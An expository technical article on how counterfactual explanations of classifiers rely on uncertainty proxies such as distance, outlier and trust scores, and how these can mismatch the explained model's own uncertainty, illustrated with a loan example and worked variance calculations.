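# Uncertainty proxies in counterfactual explanations and their mismatch with the explained model

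## What is a counterfactual explanation, and where does uncertainty come into it?

A counterfactual explanation tells someone what change to an input would have changed a model's decision. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the bank tells her that she would have got it with an income of £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) used this example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, where they proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain automated decisions. The applicant learns nothing about the inside of the model, which may have millions of parameters, but she can still use the explanation to understand or contest the refusal, or to plan her next application.

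The counterfactual is the changed version of her file, with the higher income. The classifier that refused her is the explained model, and the procedure that searches for the counterfactual is the explainer. Most explainers are post hoc, meaning they work on a model that is already trained.

Such advice is worth following only if people like her with that income exist and the model's approval has low uncertainty. Designers of explainers usually guard against bad suggestions with an uncertainty proxy, a quantity used in place of the model's own uncertainty, such as the distance to the nearest training example. Most proxies are based largely on the training data and depend little on the explained model. They can therefore accept a suggestion for which the model's prediction is highly uncertain, or reject one for which it is not.

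### The basic search

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights until its outputs fit the data. Wachter and colleagues turned this procedure round. They hold the weights fixed and adjust the input:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here x is the original input, x' the counterfactual, f the explained model and y' the output the applicant wants. The first term penalises an x' that misses the desired output, and the second penalises distance from the original. The explainer solves for x', raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to y'. The search can get stuck in a local minimum, so Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result. They suggest measuring distance by dividing the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies,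 and adding up the results. Minimising this sum tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps explanations short.

The formula has terms for reaching the desired output and for keeping the distance small, but none for whether x' could exist. Wachter and colleagues ran into this problem with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score. They searched for the changes that would make the network predict an average grade, and measured distance by plain squared differences. With race held to its two permitted values, the search moved one student's grade-point average from 2.7 to 8.4 and another's from 3.7 to −1.6. When they divided each feature's squared change by a measure of that feature's spread, the suggested averages became realistic, lying between 2.6 and 3.5. The new distance kept the search away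 from impossible values, but the network was unchanged and still returned an ordinary prediction for a student with a negative grade-point average.

### The resemblance to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. Wachter and colleagues noticed that one common definition, the smallest change that alters the classification, describes "a counterfactual by a different name". How close the two are becomes clear in Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*. They approximate the model's score near the input by a linear function, f(x) = w·x + b, where a score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5. The shortest step that brings the score to a target s is then

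$$\delta = \frac{s - f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

DeepFool, a standard attack on image classifiers, takes the step −f(x)w/‖w‖², which is the same vector as the counterfactual step when s = 0. Real models are only roughly linear around a given input, so the two steps match exactly only under the linear approximation. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for a second well-known attack under particular settings, and they bound the distance between the solutions under other settings. They also show that one explainer and one attack that both restrict their search to the output of a generative model solve the same problem when they share a generator.

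With a target score of 0, the search stops on the decision boundary, where the model gives the two classes equal probability. The closest counterfactual is therefore also the one with the most uncertain prediction.

Researchers disagree about whether counterfactuals and adversarial examples are the same thing. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call them formally equivalent and say they differ in whether the change means something to a person, as a change in income does and a change in four hundred pixel values does not. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, objects that an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly. He imagines a classifier that is right about every input, which would still have counterfactuals, since some other input always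 gets another label, but no adversarial examples. His argument seems sound, and it changes the practical question to whether the model is right at x'. In his loan example, the applicant gets her loan by declaring two more pets than she has. A hypothetical applicant has no recorded true label, so an explainer can only look for signs that the model is reliable in that region.

Drawing on earlier work on adversarial examples, Freiesleben points out that in a high-dimensional space, such as that of images, the training examples fill a tiny part of the volume and examples of different classes lie far apart. The nearest input with a different label is therefore likely to be unlike anything in the training data, so the model has to extrapolate. He also reports rival accounts, including one in which classifiers pick up features that are predictive but fragile. He expects less trouble with tables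 of a few meaningful variables, because models extrapolate better there and a distance that favours few changes tends to preserve the dependencies between variables. Problems can still occur with only three variables, as in the example of the student with a negative grade-point average.

### Validity, plausibility and data support

A counterfactual's validity is whether the explained model assigns it to the desired class, or the probability with which it does. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) computes validity as the share of individuals whose counterfactual gets the desired label. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue for using the probability instead. The label is the same whether the model gives approval a probability of 51% or 99%.

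Plausibility is how likely the counterfactual is under the true distribution of the desired class. Schut, Key and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, estimate it from the training data and break it up by Bayes' rule:

$$p(x' \mid y') \propto p(y' \mid x')\, p(x')$$

The first factor is the chance that an input like x' belongs to the desired class, and the second is how common such inputs are overall. Both have to be reasonably high. A very small house in a cheap area is common, but it is an implausible example of an expensive house.

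That house has plenty of data support, which is how well observed examples of any class cover the region around an input. Because data support depends on the particular sample and plausibility on the population behind it, an input can also be plausible but poorly supported. For example, an unusual but possible applicant may have no close neighbour in the bank's records. Sokol and colleagues criticise explainers that use only previously observed points for treating atypical cases as impossible.

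*Counterfactual Training* (2026) defines faithfulness with the same formula as plausibility, but replaces the true distribution of inputs for the desired class with the one the model has learned. A faithful counterfactual can therefore be implausible if the learned distribution differs from the true one.

### Aleatoric, epistemic and total uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or class overlap in the data, and more examples do not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more examples can reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary can resolve only the uncertainty about the word. The bank faces aleatoric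 uncertainty when many past borrowers have near-identical files and half of them defaulted. Another thousand such files would not change the odds, although a new variable that distinguishes the borrowers who defaulted from those who repaid might. The bank faces epistemic uncertainty when its records contain only three borrowers of a particular kind.

A single probability cannot separate the two. As Hüllermeier and Waegeman show, a coin known to be fair and a coin of wholly unknown bias both yield a probability of 1/2 for heads once one averages over the possible biases. Something has to represent the range of models that the data leave open, and a common choice is an ensemble, several models trained for the same task. Let M members give class probabilities p₁(x), …, p_M(x), and let H be the Shannon entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), which for two classes runs from 0 bits (certainty) to 1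 bit (even odds). Then

$$\underbrace{H\!\left(\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_i p_i(x)\right)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_i H(p_i(x))}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{the difference}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Total uncertainty is the entropy of the ensemble members' average prediction. The aleatoric part is the average of the members' individual entropies, the uncertainty that remains, on average, after choosing a single member. The rest comes from disagreement among the members.

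Suppose both members of a two-member ensemble give an applicant a 50% chance of repaying. The mean prediction is 50/50, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the aleatoric part is 1 bit and the epistemic part is 0. If one member instead gives a second applicant 90/10 and the other gives 10/90, the mean is still 50/50 and the total is still 1 bit. But each member's entropy is now only 0.47 bits, so the aleatoric part is 0.47 bits and the epistemic part is 0.53. The two applicants look the same on average, but more data of the same kind will not reduce the uncertainty for the first, while it probably will for the second. Until that data arrives, the second applicant's approval may depend on which member the bank happened to deploy.

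A counterfactual with a high average probability for the desired class avoids both conditions. At a mean of 99%, the total uncertainty is about 0.08 bits, and neither of its parts can exceed that. Raising the probability is therefore enough as far as the ensemble's members disagree where they should, which depends on how one builds and measures the ensemble. It is not enough for a single ordinary neural network. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that such a network outputs probabilities with no information about how far to trust them, so 99% may come from a region where another network, trained equally well on the same data, would give 20%.

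### Why explainers use proxies

Post hoc explainers have to take the model as they find it, and few deployed models come with an ensemble attached. Some return only a label. Others return a score that looks like a probability but is poorly calibrated, meaning that events with a score of 90% do not happen nine times in ten. Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a network trained on handwritten digits that was about 99% sure that a picture of a shirt was an eight. The better estimators, they add, need something from the model or its owner, such as particular layers in the network or the computing time to train an ensemble. The training data are often easier to come by, and the proxies in use fall into four families:

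- **Distance.** The explainer measures how far the counterfactual lies from observed examples, either the nearest one or, as in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026), all training examples of the desired class on average.
- **Outlier score.** A score such as the Local Outlier Factor, which *CONFEX* (2025) uses to measure plausibility, rates how isolated a point is relative to its nearest neighbours.
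- **Generative model.** A second model learns what the data look like, and the explainer either searches within its output or checks how well it can reconstruct the counterfactual, as *Fair Recourse for All* does with an autoencoder.
- **Trust score.** This is the distance from the input to the nearest class other than the predicted one, divided by the distance to the predicted class, so that a high value speaks for the prediction.

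Of these only the trust score needs anything from the explained model to compute its value, and all it takes is the predicted label.

### Data support or the model's uncertainty?

Researchers use these quantities for two purposes and do not always distinguish them. *CONFEX* and *Fair Recourse for All* assess whether a counterfactual looks like real data, which is a question about data support. Delaney and colleagues recommend trust scores both for detecting inputs unlike the training data and as a proxy for uncertainty. The second use involves a claim about the model, and a proxy can detect unfamiliar inputs well but still be a poor measure of the model's uncertainty.

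Using data support as a measure of epistemic uncertainty relies on an assumption. Schut and colleagues state explicitly that they assume a Bayesian classifier has low epistemic uncertainty near its training data and higher uncertainty farther away, and they cite experiments on ensembles of neural networks as support. Sokol and colleagues give a simple counterexample to show that this doesn't hold for every model. In a linear classifier, certainty rises with distance from the decision boundary, whether or not there are any data there. If a counterfactual is far out on the approved side, a proxy based on distance from the training data can correctly show that it has little data nearby, but will wrongly indicate high uncertainty when the model's uncertainty is close to zero.

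Aleatoric uncertainty causes the reverse error. If the counterfactual lies among the borrowers of whom half defaulted, it has many close neighbours, so distance and outlier scores do not flag it. Yet a model that has learned the data well will predict a 50% probability of default there, which is a total uncertainty of 1 bit.

A more general problem is that data support depends only on the data. If a bank trains a linear model and a neural network on the same records, an applicant's distance or outlier score is the same whichever model the bank deploys. If the two models differ in their uncertainty about her, that score cannot accurately reflect both. Sokol and colleagues therefore warn that proxies may be unreliable when they do not suit the kind of model being explained.

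The proxy may sometimes be a better guide than the model. The linear classifier's certainty far from any data comes from its assumptions, so if the bank's counterfactual lies there, the applicant may do better to trust the proxy. When the two differ, they are measuring different things at that input, and we need further evidence to tell which is the better guide.

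## Why does the same input carry different uncertainty under different kinds of model?

A model class is the set of functions a learning procedure can choose from, such as all linear classifiers. Epistemic uncertainty is about which model is right, so it depends on which models are candidates. Two banks with identical records can therefore differ in their uncertainty about the same applicant if one fits a linear model and the other fits a more flexible one.

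Sokol and colleagues warn that uncertainty proxies "may be unreliable" because an input's uncertainty depends on the kind of model. To show how much the model class matters, they compare linear classifiers with quadratic ones, linear models with decision trees, and a plain linear model with one that has an extra class for unfamiliar inputs.

### Linear and quadratic classifiers

The comparison with quadratic classifiers comes from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, who explain it in an idealised setting known as version space learning. The labels contain no noise, and the true function belongs to the model class H. A candidate model drops out as soon as it misclassifies one training example. The survivors form the version space V, and their predictions for a new input x form the set Y(x):

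$$V = \{h \in H : h(x_i) = y_i \text{ for all } i\}, \qquad Y(x) = \{h(x) : h \in V\}$$

If all the hypotheses consistent with the training data agree about x, the prediction is certain. Any disagreement is epistemic uncertainty, because noise-free labels rule out aleatoric uncertainty.

Suppose the bank's records form two clusters, one of approved and one of refused applicants, and a new applicant lies well over on the approved side but far from both clusters. Every straight line that separates the clusters may still place her with the approved applicants, in which case her prediction is certain under linear models. If the bank also considers quadratic boundaries, some of the curves that separate the clusters will pass between her and the approved applicants, and others will not. These boundaries give her different predictions, so her outcome is now uncertain even though the bank's records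 are the same.

In a second example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, each model is a rectangle that labels everything inside it positive. If the sides must be parallel to the axes, one of the three test points lies inside every rectangle that fits the training data and another lies outside all of them, so only the third is uncertain. All three points become uncertain when the rectangles may be tilted.

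If one model class contains another, its version space contains the other's version space, and its set of possible predictions for each input contains the other's set. Enlarging the class can therefore make a certain prediction uncertain, but never the reverse. With noisy data, a larger class also tends to bring more uncertainty. According to *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), epistemic uncertainty is higher for a larger hypothesis space (another name for the model class), and the learner needs more data to resolve it. This isn't a strict rule, because a Bayesian learner also gives the candidates different weights, which affect the result.

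### Linear models and decision trees

A decision tree splits the inputs into boxes, for example at an income of £40,000, and gives every input in a box the same probability, usually the share of the box's training examples that belong to the desired class. Sokol and colleagues point out that a linear model's uncertainty depends largely on the distance from the decision boundary, whereas a tree's depends on the boxes and on the number and classes of the training examples in each.

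A decision tree might have a box that covers all incomes above £40,000 and holds 40 past borrowers, of whom 36 repaid. The tree gives a 90% chance of repayment to an applicant on £45,000 and to one on £4 million, although a distance or outlier score would differ sharply between them. If the next box down holds only ten borrowers, of whom nine repaid, its estimate is also 90%, but the standard error is about 9.5 percentage points, against 4.7 in the upper box. The uncertainty therefore jumps at £40,000, even though the distance to the nearest borrower may hardly change there.

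Sokol and colleagues add that a slight change to the model class, such as closing the boxes on all sides, could drastically alter the predictions and their uncertainty. If the top box ended at the highest income on record, the applicant on £4 million would fall outside every box, and the tree would have no examples from which to estimate a probability for her.

Model classes can also differ in their uncertainty where training data is dense. In one example, four equally large groups of borrowers sit at the corners of a square. Borrowers at two opposite corners always repay, and those at the other two always default. The best-fitting logistic regression, a linear model that outputs probabilities, gives a 50% probability of default at every corner, which is a total uncertainty of 1 bit. A tree that splits on both features gives 0% or 100%, which is 0 bits. Every corner is full of training examples,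 so the distance to the nearest one is zero under either model.

The logistic regressions in an ensemble trained on plenty of these data would all predict 50%, so the entropy formula would classify the full bit of uncertainty as aleatoric, even though nothing about the borrowers is random. Hüllermeier and Waegeman warn against treating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as absolute notions, because both depend on the setting, including the features and the model class.

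### Adding a background class

A linear classifier makes confident predictions even far from its training data. One remedy is to extend the classifier with the general technique in *Background Check* (Perello-Nieto, Silva Filho and colleagues, 2016), which assesses how far new inputs differ from the training data. *Background Check* distinguishes a foreground distribution, which the training data represent, from a background distribution, and develops the method for four possible relationships between them. The extended classifier can abstain from predicting, identify outliers and assess its confidence better.

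The effect on an approval follows from the rules of probability:

$$P(\text{approve}, \text{foreground} \mid x) = P(\text{approve} \mid x, \text{foreground}) \times P(\text{foreground} \mid x)$$

If the linear classifier gives a remote applicant a 99% chance of approval but the probability that she belongs to the foreground is only 20%, the product is about 20%.

The extra class also changes the explanation. Sokol and colleagues draw the counterfactuals that an uncertainty-guided explainer would choose for the two versions of the model. With the plain linear model, the best direction is perpendicular to the decision boundary. With the background class, it is skewed because the model's epistemic uncertainty now reflects the shape of the data. The same applicant therefore gets different advice, which Sokol and colleagues consider acceptable. They want explanations to meet the same standards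 under every model, even if the suggested changes differ.

*All You Need for Counterfactual Explainability Is Principled and Reliable Estimate* (Sokol and Hüllermeier, 2025), the first version of the paper, already objects to correcting a model afterwards, because the final predictions no longer match the model's own assumptions. If a bank needs uncertainty to rise away from the data, the paper suggests that it consider a model class that already behaves that way. The correction does, however, bring the model closer to the assumptions behind distance proxies, so a proxy that suited the plain linear model badly may suit the extended one much better.

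These comparisons are based on reasoning about how each model class works. Sokol and colleagues do not test them across classes, since all the models explained in their experiments are ensembles of neural networks. Their work therefore does not show how often a proxy and a model disagree in practice, or by how much. Calculating how much they can disagree is easier.

### An example with four observations

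The example uses regression (predicting a number) because the uncertainty then has an exact formula. Suppose a bank predicts the profit on a loan, in thousands of pounds, from a single standardised feature x, and approves the loan if the predicted profit is positive. Its records contain two loans at x = −2 and two at x = 2. The average profit is 1 at each point, and individual profits vary around their expected value with a known variance of 0.1. An explainer generates a counterfactual at x = 0.

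The observation nearest to x = 0 is 2 units away, and every other point between −2 and 2 is closer to the data. A proxy based on distance to the nearest instance therefore ranks x = 0 as the most uncertain point in that range.

Suppose first that the bank fits a straight line by least squares. The variance of the fitted mean at x is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\right) = 0.1\left(\frac{1}{4} + \frac{x^2}{16}\right)$$

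where σ² is the noise variance, n the number of loans and x̄ their average position. This gives 0.05 at x = 2 and 0.025 at x = 0. The line passes through the average profit at each end, and an average of two loans has a variance of 0.1/2 = 0.05. At x = 0 the height of the line is the average of all four profits, which has a variance of 0.1/4 = 0.025. The line is most certain exactly where the proxy is at its worst.

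A Gaussian process treats the unknown function as random and uses a kernel to set how strongly its values at two inputs vary together. A common choice, which TU Delft's *Lecture 3 Gaussian Processes* calls the squared exponential kernel, is

$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Here σ_f² is the prior variance, the uncertainty before any data arrive, and ℓ is the length scale, which sets how far the influence of an observation reaches. Let both equal 1, and let the prior mean be zero. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the variance of a new observation, and without its noise term the formula gives the variance of the function itself:

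$$k(x,x) - k(x,X)\,\big(K + 0.1\,I\big)^{-1} k(X,x)$$

X contains the positions of the four loans, K contains the kernel values between them, and I is the identity matrix. The function's value at 0 has a covariance of e⁻² ≈ 0.135 with its value at either group of loans. The two groups are practically independent, with a covariance of e⁻⁸ ≈ 0.0003, so each reduces the variance at x = 0 by about 0.135²/1.05 ≈ 0.017. This leaves about 0.97 of the original 1. At x = 2 the variance is about 1 − 1/1.05 ≈ 0.05. The Gaussian process is therefore about 20 times as uncertain at 0 as at 2, which matches the proxy here.

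A quadratic curve with no prior gives no usable answer at x = 0. Every curve of the form 1 + c(x² − 4) passes through both averages, so every value of c fits the data equally well. The height at x = 0 is 1 − 4c, which is −1 for c = 0.5 and 3 for c = −0.5. To get a finite variance, the bank has to assume something about the curvature. If it gives c a normal prior with mean 0 and variance τ², and assumes nothing about the other coefficients, the variance at x = 0 is 0.025 + 16τ². With τ = 0 the curve becomes the straight line again. With τ = 0.1 the variance is 0.185, and with τ = 1 it is about 16. More loans at x = −2 and x = 2 would reduce only the 0.025 term.

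The table gives these variances, as well as those for a Gaussian process with a length scale of 10 and for an input at x = 4, outside the range of the data.

| | x = 0 | x = 2 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest observation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Variance, straight line | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| Variance, Gaussian process, length scale 1 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Variance, Gaussian process, length scale 10 | 0.026 | 0.040 | 0.082 |
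| Variance, quadratic without a prior | undetermined | 0.05 | undetermined |

The models have nearly the same uncertainty at x = 2, where there are data. They differ in the gap and beyond the last observation, where an explainer most needs an estimate of the model's uncertainty. The two Gaussian processes differ only in their length scale, but one is more uncertain at x = 0 and the other at x = 2. So knowing that the explained model is a Gaussian process is not enough to tell whether the proxy suits it.

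### Why one score cannot fit every model

Distance, outlier and trust scores depend only on the input x, the training data and, for the trust score, the explained model's predicted label. Two models trained on the same data that predict the same label at x therefore get the same score, however much their uncertainty differs. If their uncertainties are u₁ and u₂, any single estimate must be wrong by at least |u₁ − u₂|/2 for at least one of the models.

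At x = 0, the bank's straight-line model predicts a profit of 1 and its Gaussian process with length scale 1 predicts about 0.26, so both approve the loan. The line's prediction is more than six standard deviations above zero, so a positive expected profit is practically certain under the line. The Gaussian process has a standard deviation of about 0.98, so its probability of a positive expected profit is only about 60%. A proxy that accepts this counterfactual for one model must also accept it for the other.

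Converting distance into uncertainty separately for each model can correct the scale, but it cannot distinguish inputs that have the same distance. The points x = 0 and x = 4 are both 2 units from the nearest loan, but the line's variance is five times as large at x = 4 as at x = 0, so no function of that distance can give both values.

The argument holds for a fixed input. In practice, an explainer uses the model to search for a counterfactual, so a different model will often lead to a different counterfactual with a different score. Some proxies also use more of the model than one predicted label. If an explainer relabels the training examples with the model's predictions, the two models' scores are guaranteed to match only if the models also agree on those examples. The argument does not apply to a distance measured in a neural network's internal layers, because that distance changes with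 the network.

A distance score can still work if it is designed for one model class. The variance formula for the straight line uses the loans' positions but not their profits, so the bank could compute it without fitting the line. Apart from constants, it is the squared distance from the centre of the data. That distance ranks inputs by uncertainty perfectly for the line but badly for the Gaussian process with length scale 1. The mistake in the example is therefore choosing a distance without considering the model class.

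### When data support and model uncertainty coincide

A proxy that fails to measure the model's uncertainty can still measure data support correctly. There are no loans within 2 units of x = 0 whichever model the bank fits, and a designer who wants counterfactuals to resemble past applicants needs to know that. Sokol and colleagues themselves measure plausibility in their evaluation by the distance to the nearest member of a reference population, a calculation that does not use the explained model.

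They also propose the reverse substitution, using the model's epistemic uncertainty as a direct measure of plausibility, but their own argument about model classes limits this proposal. Under the straight line, epistemic uncertainty is lowest at x = 0, so a counterfactual there would meet a limit on that uncertainty despite the lack of nearby data. Replacing either quantity with the other is safe only if the model's uncertainty rises where data are sparse.

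Local methods, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, predict from the closest training examples and assume no global shape for the relation between inputs and outcomes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain that epistemic uncertainty in these methods appears where the learner has seen no examples, which makes low data density a reasonable proxy for it.

For Gaussian processes the match can be exact. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, describe the squared exponential kernel as isotropic, meaning that it depends only on the distance between two inputs. If all n loans were at one place and the prior variance were 1, the variance at a distance r from them would be

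$$1 - \frac{e^{-r^2/\ell^2}}{1 + \sigma^2/n}$$

The variance rises with r, so it ranks all inputs in the same order as distance does, but the two grow at different rates. With two loans and a length scale of 1, the variance is about 0.05 at r = 0, 0.65 at r = 1 and 0.98 at r = 2. Beyond that it hardly rises, while the distance keeps growing. The nearest-instance distance also does not depend on the number of loans. At r = 0 it is always zero, but the variance is 0.09 with one loan and 0.005 with twenty.

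With loans in several places, the match depends on the length scale. If it is short compared with the gaps in the data, each observation reduces uncertainty only nearby. If it is long, observations on both sides of a gap together reduce uncertainty in the middle, as they do for the straight line. An open-ended box in a decision tree likewise extends information from the examples inside it far beyond them. Neural networks are harder to place because, as a class, they are flexible enough to allow many different predictions in a gap, but a single trained network often makes confident predictions there.

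When the two quantities differ, the model's figure may be the misleading one. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish model uncertainty, which is about which model class is right, from approximation uncertainty, which is about how close the fitted model is to the best one in its class. The line's variance of 0.025 covers only approximation uncertainty. If the true relation is the quadratic with c = 0.5, the true expected profit at x = 0 is −1. The line predicts 1 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so it is wrong by more than twelve standard deviations. More loans at x = −2 and x = 2 would only make the bank surer of the wrong value. A loan at x = 0 could reveal the error, and the proxy correctly shows that the bank has no loans nearby.

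A more flexible class reduces model uncertainty, but its approximation uncertainty tends to be high where data are sparse. Hüllermeier and Waegeman consider a full analysis of model uncertainty impractical because it would require assessing whole classes of models, and they accept that learning always needs some assumptions. Whether the distance or the line's variance is the better guide at x = 0 therefore depends on why the bank chose a line. If the bank has good independent reasons to believe that profit is linear in x, the four loans support the counterfactual well, and the proxy would wrongly reject it. If the bank chose the line for convenience, nothing in its records confirms the prediction at x = 0.

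Users who see only a model's outputs may not know what kind of model it is. Sokol and Hüllermeier concede that proxies are largely unavoidable when the model is an inaccessible black box. If the bank's system returns only "approve" at x = 0, an applicant cannot tell whether the model is the straight line, whose uncertainty is lowest at this input, or the Gaussian process with length scale 1, whose prediction here is close to a guess.

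## How is a model's own uncertainty measured, and when is the measurement wrong?

To show that a proxy doesn't match a model's uncertainty, a researcher needs to measure that uncertainty separately. There are exact formulas for the uncertainty of the bank's straight line and its Gaussian process, but for most neural networks it can only be estimated, and each estimator relies on assumptions that can fail. Sokol and colleagues want explainers to use the model's uncertainty instead of proxies, but they concede that methods for estimating it reliably are still somewhat underdeveloped.

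### Softmax probabilities

A neural network classifier computes one score per class, f₁(x), …, f_K(x), and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r(x)}}$$

The simplest measure of uncertainty is one minus the model's largest predicted class probability. It requires no computation beyond the prediction, but it assumes the probabilities are as meaningful at the counterfactual as they are near the training data. Training fits the probabilities to labelled examples and puts no direct constraint on them elsewhere.

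Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved how badly this assumption can fail. Their theorem covers networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, t) for an input t. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If someone multiplies an input x by an ever larger factor α, the result eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on the score of class k is α v_k·x + a_k, with v_k and a_k fixed. If k* is the class with the largest v_k·x, then

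$$p_{k^*}(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k^*} e^{\alpha (v_l - v_{k^*})\cdot x \,+\, a_l - a_{k^*}}} \;\longrightarrow\; 1$$

because α multiplies a negative number in every exponent. With two classes, equal constants and a difference of 1 between the two values of v_k·x, the probability is 73% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 5 and 99.995% at α = 10. The theorem holds in almost every direction, provided that no two classes share the same v_k within a region. Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence that divides all scores by a constant, changes only how large α has to be.

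The factor can be small in practice. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise images until networks trained on four image collections reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor ranged from 1.5 for handwritten digits to 28.1 for house numbers. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the permitted range, but after the researchers moved those values back into the range, the networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images. Training the networks to assign equal probability to every class on noise raised the median factor for digits to 3 × 10¹⁵, but the median for a collection of photographs in 100 classes was only 9.9 after this training.

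The result depends on the model class. Hein and colleagues also prove that a network of radial basis functions, each of which responds only near one training example, gives all classes nearly equal probabilities when the input is far from the data. A distance proxy would suit that network much better than a ReLU network.

Income has no fixed upper limit, so the theorem applies directly to the bank's data. But an explainer that penalises distance will seldom return an extreme income, and the theorem doesn't cover inputs just outside the data.

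### Bayesian posteriors and Monte Carlo dropout

A Bayesian prediction averages over every setting θ of the model's weights:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

The posterior p(θ | D) weights each parameter setting θ by how well it fits the data D and how plausible it was beforehand. Its spread is the right measure of epistemic uncertainty if the model class, the prior and the assumed noise are all correct. Ulmer and Cinà (2020) explain in *Know Your Limits* that nobody can compute the posterior exactly for neural networks. Researchers therefore average over a limited number of networks, which they obtain in different ways.

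Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, and the Monte Carlo version keeps doing this during prediction. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) describes the procedure for regression. The same input goes through the network T times, and each pass returns a mean μ_t and a noise variance σ_t². The average of the means is the prediction, the variance of the means is the epistemic estimate, and the average of the noise variances is the aleatoric estimate. For classification, each pass returns class probabilities, and the entropy formula for ensembles applies.

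The method assumes that networks with different units switched off resemble draws from the posterior. A linear model shows how this can go wrong. Suppose each term w_i x_i drops out with probability q, and the remaining terms grow by a factor of 1/(1 − q) to compensate. The variance of the output is then

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_i (w_i x_i)^2$$

The formula does not include the number of training examples, so once the weights have settled, a thousand times as much data does not change the estimate, even though the epistemic uncertainty has almost vanished. The designer's choice of q sets the estimate's scale.

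### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. The seed determines things like the initial weights and the order of the training examples (*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2025). The networks' disagreement is a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty if networks that fit the data equally well make different predictions wherever the data allow more than one answer.

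The method does not guarantee such differences. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which evaluates networks used in place of engineering simulations, notes that neither dropout nor an ensemble explicitly compares an input with the training data. If the ensemble's members converge to highly correlated solutions, its estimated uncertainty is low even when their shared prediction is inaccurate.

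Ulmer and Cinà extended the analysis of ReLU networks to ensembles and dropout. They proved that when one feature grows without limit, four common measures each approach a fixed value: the largest softmax probability, the variance of the class probabilities, the entropy of the average prediction and the epistemic part of that entropy. The fixed value need not be low. Suppose that as an applicant's income grows, each of ten ensemble members comes to assign almost all probability to one outcome. The entropy of the average prediction approaches zero if all ten predict repayment, but 0.47 bits, all of it epistemic, if nine predict repayment and one predicts default. In both cases the entropy levels off, so it no longer reflects how far the input is from the data.

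The theorem assumes that, in the outermost region, every feature affects every class score in every member. This assumption fails, for example, when a decision boundary runs parallel to the axis of the growing feature. In plots on a small synthetic data set, Ulmer and Cinà found large areas of constant uncertainty for ordinary ensembles and for dropout, but fewer for an ensemble trained to keep its members different. They also found that the epistemic measure was lowest around the training data, as it should be. They conclude that these methods may detect some unfamiliar inputs, but not reliably.

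### Newer evidence on ensembles

These proofs concern extreme inputs, whereas most counterfactuals lie closer to the data. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) tested models for fluid simulation on inputs outside the region covered by their training data. An exact Gaussian process gave the best uncertainty estimates, followed by a deep ensemble. For every method except the ensemble, uncertainty varied simply with distance from the training data, but several methods had their largest error at an input that was not the farthest away. The ensemble was overconfident at the border of the training data, where a search for a small change could easily stop.

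Ensembles of graph neural networks, which process networks of connected items such as road sensors, can fail more severely. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that independently trained members converge to very similar functions. An earlier computer vision study had reported epistemic uncertainty about five times as large as aleatoric uncertainty, but in the graph networks epistemic uncertainty was much smaller than aleatoric. When the input distribution changed, errors grew but the members' predictions still agreed, and ensembling improved the log-likelihood by less than 3%. The paper attributes some of this to smoothing in graph networks, so the failure may be milder in networks that process ordinary tables.

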